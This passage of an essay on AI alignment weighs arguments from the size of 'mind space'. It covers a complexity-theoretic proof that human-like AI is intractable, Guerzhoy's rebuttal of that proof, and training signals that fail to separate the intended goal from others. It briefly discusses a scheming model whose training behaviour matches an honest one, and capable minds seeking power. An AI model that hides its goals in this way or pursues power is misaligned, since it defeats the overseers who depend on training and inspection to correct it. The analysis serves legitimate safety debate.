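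This seems right to me as a reply to an argument from size alone, but it is less clear that Gyges has shown that the people in question rely on size alone. One piece of evidence is Yudkowsky's 2013 statement that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing we consider worthwhile. That statement is about what would follow from a random goal, not whether training produces one. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote in their 2025 book that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it was trained. Gyges thinks such confidence makes sense only if they are comparing the sizes of two sets. It could also come from a belief that training can't reliably select the intended goal, which would be a claim about the search.

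### The intractability proof

Another argument about large spaces concludes that nobody will build a human-like AI by machine learning in the foreseeable future. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they prove that the task is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow beyond any practical limit as situations become more complex. According to Gyges, they illustrate this by estimating that a fifteen-minute conversation allows about 10^270 situations.

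This number can't establish the conclusion by itself. The Occam bound depends on how many rules the learner considers, so it requires the same number of examples whether those rules apply to 24 days or to 10^270 conversations. Even with enough examples, a computer may not be able to quickly find a rule that fits them, and the proof is about that difficulty.

van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect samples of what people do in various situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs a program of at most K bits whose behaviour is appropriate slightly more often than chance, and her method only has to succeed some of the time.

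The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We get labelled examples and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling which is the case is intractable. (Like most results of this kind, this assumes a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept.)

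Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If any program beat chance after enough attempts, we would conclude that a perfect short program exists, and otherwise that none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

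Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the last step changes the method's task. Dr Ingenia needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on sources that have nothing to do with people.

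The same proof would work for the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks have learned to classify, instead of human behaviour. It would even work for deciding whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy. So the theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, a limit researchers had known in general terms since the 1980s. Gyges adds that the argument from size would seem to rule out a phone's autocorrect.

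One might repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour contains examples too hard to learn from. Guerzhoy answers that people do long calculations with pen and paper, and that the task may become much easier if the data include their working. Without the working, the task may no longer be interesting. A machine can be human-like without predicting messages encrypted with a secret one-time key, which nobody can do.

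van Rooij and colleagues expected the objection that existing systems already seem human-like. They reply that careful testing exposes such systems as "decoys" that are wrong in exponentially many situations. But a system that was wrong in 10^260 of 10^270 equally likely situations would make one mistake in ten billion. To show that the failures matter, they would need the share of situations in which a system fails, weighted by how often those situations arise.

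Guerzhoy's proof leaves open whether the structure of human behaviour makes it feasible to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim otherwise.

### Structure that leads to the wrong target

People who argue from size can fairly reply that structure helps only if it leads to the target we want. Suppose the person marking our guesses in the guessing game works from a copy of the secret string with one wrong word. We still finish within 30,000 guesses, but with the wrong string. Similarly, a farmer who wants tasty tomatoes but always keeps seed from the heaviest ones will get heavier tomatoes, which may not be tastier.

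Now suppose the copy is correct but the marker accepts any word in the tenth place. The marks quickly settle the other nine words and reduce 6 × 10^44 strings to 30,000. Only one of those is the string we want, and no amount of further marking can identify it. We should worry about the same problem with a schemer, because its behaviour in training can match an honest model's. Training could rule out nearly every mind in a trillion-bit space and still not distinguish between the two.

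Even then, our chance of getting the last word right wouldn't necessarily be one in 30,000. If the first nine words were "The cat sat by the fire and began to", most English speakers would try "purr" long before "parliament". Learning methods also favor some answers over others. Gyges relies on something like this when pointing out that models learn from human text and that it would be hard to make an intelligent system without giving it a great deal of information about human values. But a system could know about those values without pursuing them, and Gyges accepts that many goals involving humans are bad for humans.

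Gyges also complains that those who expect catastrophe accept structure selectively. They argue that capable minds with all sorts of goals will seek power, because power is useful for nearly anything, but they don't look for structure that would lead to a good outcome. However, if power is useful for most goals, nobody has to arrange for an AI to discover this, whereas developers who want to steer an AI towards one particular goal need some signal that distinguishes that goal from the others.

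Such a signal might come from inside the model. Gyges says that developers can inspect an AI's internal state directly, which they can't do with a human brain, and that they need to understand a system only well enough to take the next step safely. If inspection reveals a model's goal, developers can mark the tenth word, and the number of minds on the list no longer matters. Developers can currently read every parameter, but they have no reliable way to infer a goal from the parameters.
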